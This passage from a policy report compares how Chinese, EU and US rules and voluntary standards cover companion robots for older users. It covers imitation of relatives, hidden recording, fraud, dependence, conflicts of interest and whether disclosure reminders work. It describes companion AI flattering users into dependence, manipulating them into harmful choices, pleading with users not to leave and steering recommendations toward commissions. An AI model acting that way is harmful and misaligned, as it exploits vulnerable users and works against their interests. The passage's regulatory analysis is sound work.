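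Robots must also not hide that they are machines or deliberately imitate a human identity in a way that misleads people. A robot that speaks in a daughter's voice could breach this if her mother takes it for her daughter. ITHome's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则* reports that developers must repeat the risk assessment after a major update and avoid one-sided exaggeration when they announce results. These duties suit a product that changes after sale, but the guidelines are not a mandatory product standard.

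### China's rules on human-like AI services

Binding rules took effect on 15 July 2026, after which several companies withdrew their companions. The rules apply to services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The full text, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), does not mention robots, but its definition does not exclude a service for having a body.

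A talking companion robot offered to the public in China would therefore probably be covered. PARO probably would not, because it imitates a seal. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, note in their commentary *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that a lifelike robot for elder care can fall under several sets of rules at once. Such a robot may also need an expert ethics review, which China requires for some systems that strongly affect people's emotions.

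Several of the July rules match harms that researchers have found in companion apps:

- Providers must not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their human relationships suffer.
- They must not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests.
- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and must not delay her by continuing the conversation. A robot that pleaded to stay on would break this rule.
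- Before closing a service, the provider must tell users in advance if it can.

Providers must also intervene if they find that a user is facing or has suffered a major financial loss, and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This could stop a fraud in progress. But if the emergency contact is a nephew who is taking the user's money, the warning will go to him. The duty also gives providers a reason to monitor conversations, which is hard to do if the record of them stays inside the robot.

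The fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for violations that endanger life or health and cause harm. That is about a fifth of the price of the most expensive U1. Regulators can also order a company to stop the service, which would threaten a large company more than a fine.

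### The ban on imitating relatives that disappeared

The December 2025 draft of these rules restricted imitation much more than the final version. Article 13, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), would have barred providers from offering services that simulate an older user's relatives or other people with a specific relationship to them. The final rules dropped this ban and prohibit virtual relatives and partners only for minors. They require providers to give older users guidance, clear risk warnings and help.

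The draft rules would have barred a Chinese company from supplying Diane's design, the robot that spoke to her husband in her voice, even with her consent. The final rules allow this if the company meets the general duties on disclosure and manipulation. The draft's ban would have prevented some deception and fraud, but it would also have stopped families from using a familiar voice to calm someone. A narrower rule could have allowed imitation if the copied person consented and there were limits on what the robot could say. The final text sets neither condition for older users.

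Two other changes favoured providers. The draft would have required separate consent before a company trained its models on any of a user's conversations, but the final rules require it only for sensitive personal information. The draft would also have required a prominent reminder that the content was AI-generated when someone first used the service or logged in again. The final rules still require providers to tell users they are dealing with AI, but require the prominent reminder only when the provider notices signs of dependence.

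In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the rules for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable and propose adding mental condition. This would improve the rules for companion robots, because a 62-year-old with dementia may need more protection than a healthy 85-year-old, who may reasonably resent special treatment.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems whether or not they have bodies. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited two practices that a companion robot could be used for. One is using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The other is exploiting someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Each is prohibited only if it materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely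 to cause, significant harm.

Whether the Act applies depends heavily on how much harm the robot causes. If a robot persuades a woman with dementia to order a meal kit she doesn't need, a single order probably causes too little harm, but an order every day for a year might qualify. The Act covers techniques that distort a person's behaviour even if the maker didn't intend them to. Slow harms, such as a user gradually seeing less of her friends, would be harder to prove.

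Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. Providers must give users this information by the first interaction. A maker could argue that a plastic robot is obviously a machine, but this is not obvious to some users with dementia. The exception depends on the circumstances, which should help those users, but a single notice on the first day would not help them.

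The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the stricter duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The high-risk list includes systems that infer emotions from biometric data, so the stricter duties could apply from December 2027 to a robot that infers its owner's mood from her face. A companion robot without this function is not automatically high-risk, although Duan and colleagues reported in April that some members of the European Parliament wanted to add AI companions to that category.

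Data-protection law already covers some of these risks. Italy's data-protection regulator fined the companion app Replika €5 million. The same law would apply to a robot's recordings, including those of visitors, such as the user's daughter, who never agreed to be recorded.

### The United States

The main federal protection is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial practices. It covers physical robots just as it covers household appliances and apps. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a seller targets a particular group, such as older people, the commission considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. This is useful for companion robots because their typical user may be in their eighties.

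A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A true but manipulative message could meet this test without deceiving anyone. The law targets businesses, so it would not help much against a nephew who misuses his aunt's robot. The aunt would have to rely on criminal law and laws against elder abuse.

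New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, may apply to ElliQ, a robot that a state agency supplies to older New Yorkers. ElliQ comes close to fitting the law's definition, which covers systems designed to simulate a continuing human-like relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition does not require a screen or exclude systems with a body. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

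California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot by its humanlike responses and its ability to meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. It excludes stand-alone voice assistants only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. This suggests that the law can cover physical devices, and a talking companion robot would be unlikely to qualify for the exclusion. The operator must tell adults that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. A robot could therefore mislead someone with dementia without the operator having to give notice, because a healthy person would not be misled. For users known to be minors, the operator must by default give a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human.

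Neither state's law bans a companion from encouraging dependence in adults. Xin (2026) argues in *价值嵌入与程序防御* that the American approach lets users decide what these relationships are like and intervenes mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their human relationships. This contrast is slightly overstated, since New York's reminders apply to everyone, but it explains why a companion that acts needy when a user says goodbye could breach China's rules and be allowed under New York's.

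### Protection of a voice and a face

The person a robot imitates and the person who uses it need different protections. Many American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. California's law covers the use of someone's voice or likeness in products without permission, so a maker that sold robots with an actor's face could be liable. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 strengthened protection against AI copies of people's voices.

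These laws fit celebrities better than relatives. A daughter who clones her father's voice for her mother's robot isn't selling anything. California protects a person's voice and likeness for 70 years after death, but only if they had commercial value when the person died, so most people's fathers would not qualify.

In the EU, a recognisable recording of a voice is personal data, so a company needs a lawful basis to process it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts purely personal or household activities. It also doesn't cover dead people's data, although member states may have their own rules for it. China's Civil Code protects a living person's likeness and voice, and close relatives can object to the misuse of a dead person's likeness.

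China's draft rules on digital humans would require a company to get separate consent before building one from someone's sensitive personal information, and to cancel it if the person withdrew consent, according to Duan and colleagues. The draft also covers the use of dead people's identities. But Tang (2026), in *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*, reports that it defines digital humans as figures in non-physical environments. The rules would therefore cover a copy of a daughter on a tablet, but probably not a silicone copy of her. The consultation closed on 6 May 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) listed the draft as still being processed.

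### Who pays when a robot causes harm

The woman who burned her hand after her robot suggested baking might be able to sue its maker for selling a defective product. The hard part would be showing that the design was defective. A scoring scheme that lets enthusiasm outweigh a safety warning could plausibly count as a defect, because the maker chose it and could have chosen a safer one.

American courts are still deciding how product liability law applies to conversation. In a Florida case about a companion chatbot, the company argued that the First Amendment protected its software's output. Duan and colleagues report that, at an early stage of the case, the court did not accept this argument and let claims about the app's design proceed as product liability claims. The ruling did not establish that the app was defective. A robot maker would have an even weaker argument that its product was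 only speech if the robot had physically harmed its user, for example by dropping something on them.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after sale, and covers medically recognised psychological harm. A maker therefore could not escape liability just because the robot learned the dangerous behaviour after the customer bought it. Ordinary sadness at losing a robot would probably not count, but a diagnosed illness might if the user could prove that a defect caused it.

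Duan and colleagues consider it unsettled in China who is responsible when a robot's own decision causes damage. Under the science ministry's guidelines, people remain responsible and developers must keep their work traceable. These rules help an investigator find out what happened, but they do not determine how to divide the cost of the damage among a maker, an agency and a family.

### Voluntary standards

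In 2010, a group of experts convened by British research councils agreed five principles of robotics. Under one of them, designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent. The group accepted that a robot pet may give pleasure by seeming to have feelings, as long as its owner can find out what it really is. This principle suits a healthy owner who can ask or look it up, but it gives little practical guidance for an owner who can't.

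IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, sets measurable levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for each of several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, a low level requires only accessible information about how the system works. At level 3, the user can ask why the system has just done something and get an immediate explanation. At level 4, the user can ask what it would do in a given situation. A widow whose Sunday reminder had moved could ask why and learn that the robot moved it after noticing her sister's calls, but she would still need some way to change the time back.

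IEEE 7014, published in 2024, covers systems that detect, respond to or simulate emotions. Designers who follow it should consider the ethics of this "emulated empathy" throughout a product's development and use. A designer of the Hyodol doll, for instance, should consider what an 82-year-old will believe when the doll says it has been waiting all day.

BS 8611, a British standard first published in 2016, applies the ordinary safety process to ethical harm. A designer lists the hazards, such as deception, loss of privacy and overdependence, estimates the risk of each, and reduces it through design, safeguards or information for users. This encourages companies to look for problems before they sell a robot. However, these standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. An agency that buys thousands of robots could make compliance a condition of the contract.

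### How the rules cover five harms

The table shows how the main rules above are likely to apply, as courts and regulators have not yet applied most of them to companion robots.

| Harm | China, July 2026 rules | China, guidelines and planned standard | EU AI Act | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a person | Ban virtual relatives for minors only | Bar imitation that misleads people about a robot's identity | Requires disclosure of AI unless obvious | State laws mainly restrict commercial use |
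| Concealed recording | Restrict sharing of conversations, but have no specific rule on cameras | Would require consent and automatic protection in private settings | Leaves most of this to data-protection law | Consumer law covers a maker that misleads buyers about it |
| Fraud | Require action when a provider finds a major loss | Would give each robot a traceable identifier | Bans manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Consumer law covers dishonest sellers, and criminal law others |
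| Fostered dependence | Forbid it as a service goal | Forbid optimising for time or attachment | Bans it only if it meets the tests for distortion and significant harm | New York and California have no general ban for adults |
| Conflict of interest | Ban manipulation into harmful decisions | Remove one incentive, but do not address commissions | Has no general duty of loyalty | A hidden commission may be deceptive |

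These rules protect users least against conflicts of interest. A maker can tell its customers that the robot is a machine, obtain consent for every recording and still design the robot's recommendations to earn commissions. None of the rules imposes the general duty of loyalty that Aguirre and colleagues or Lange propose.

### Whether reminders work

Lawmakers in China, the EU and the United States have all relied on telling users that they are dealing with a machine. Duan and colleagues expect this to make emotional dependence significantly less likely, but they cite no evidence. Chen and Hiniker's interviewees knew that their companions were software and still fell in love with them. Some people in Horstmann and colleagues' experiment gave in to a robot's pleas, although nobody had told them it was human. Disclosure can correct a false belief about what a robot is, but people who already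 know it is a machine may still become dependent on it.

The timing rules also suit long sessions with an app better than short, repeated conversations with a robot. China requires a reminder of the time spent after every two hours of continuous use. A widow who talks to her robot for 20 minutes eight times a day would use it for two hours and 40 minutes without getting a reminder. New York requires a notice at the start of an interaction, which she would get once a day.

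The interval between reminders matters even more for someone with dementia. Suppose a woman can remember for ten minutes that her companion is a robot. With a reminder every three hours, she would know this about 6% of the time. To keep her informed throughout, the robot would have to remind her every ten minutes, which would make it a poor companion and might distress her each time.

There is little direct evidence about reminders in dementia care. Most studies Wang and colleagues reviewed did not describe how staff or researchers introduced the robot, so the review cannot show whether a clearer introduction led to more accurate beliefs. A reminder might spoil the fun for people who enjoy playing along with a robot animal, as some residents of the Swedish care homes did, but protect those who would be angry to find they had been fooled.

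Users have less to remember if the signs that a robot is a machine are always present, such as a visibly mechanical body or a voice that nobody would mistake for a relative's. Such signs fit Xinhua's description of the planned Chinese standard better than a spoken announcement would. But they also fail if the user can't interpret them, and some people mistake even a simple toy doll for a baby.

Researchers could compare a spoken reminder, a permanent sign and a plainly synthetic voice, and record what users believe about the robot and how much each option distresses them. If many users still mistook the robot for their daughter, a regulator could require the maker to change the robot's voice instead of adding another notice.
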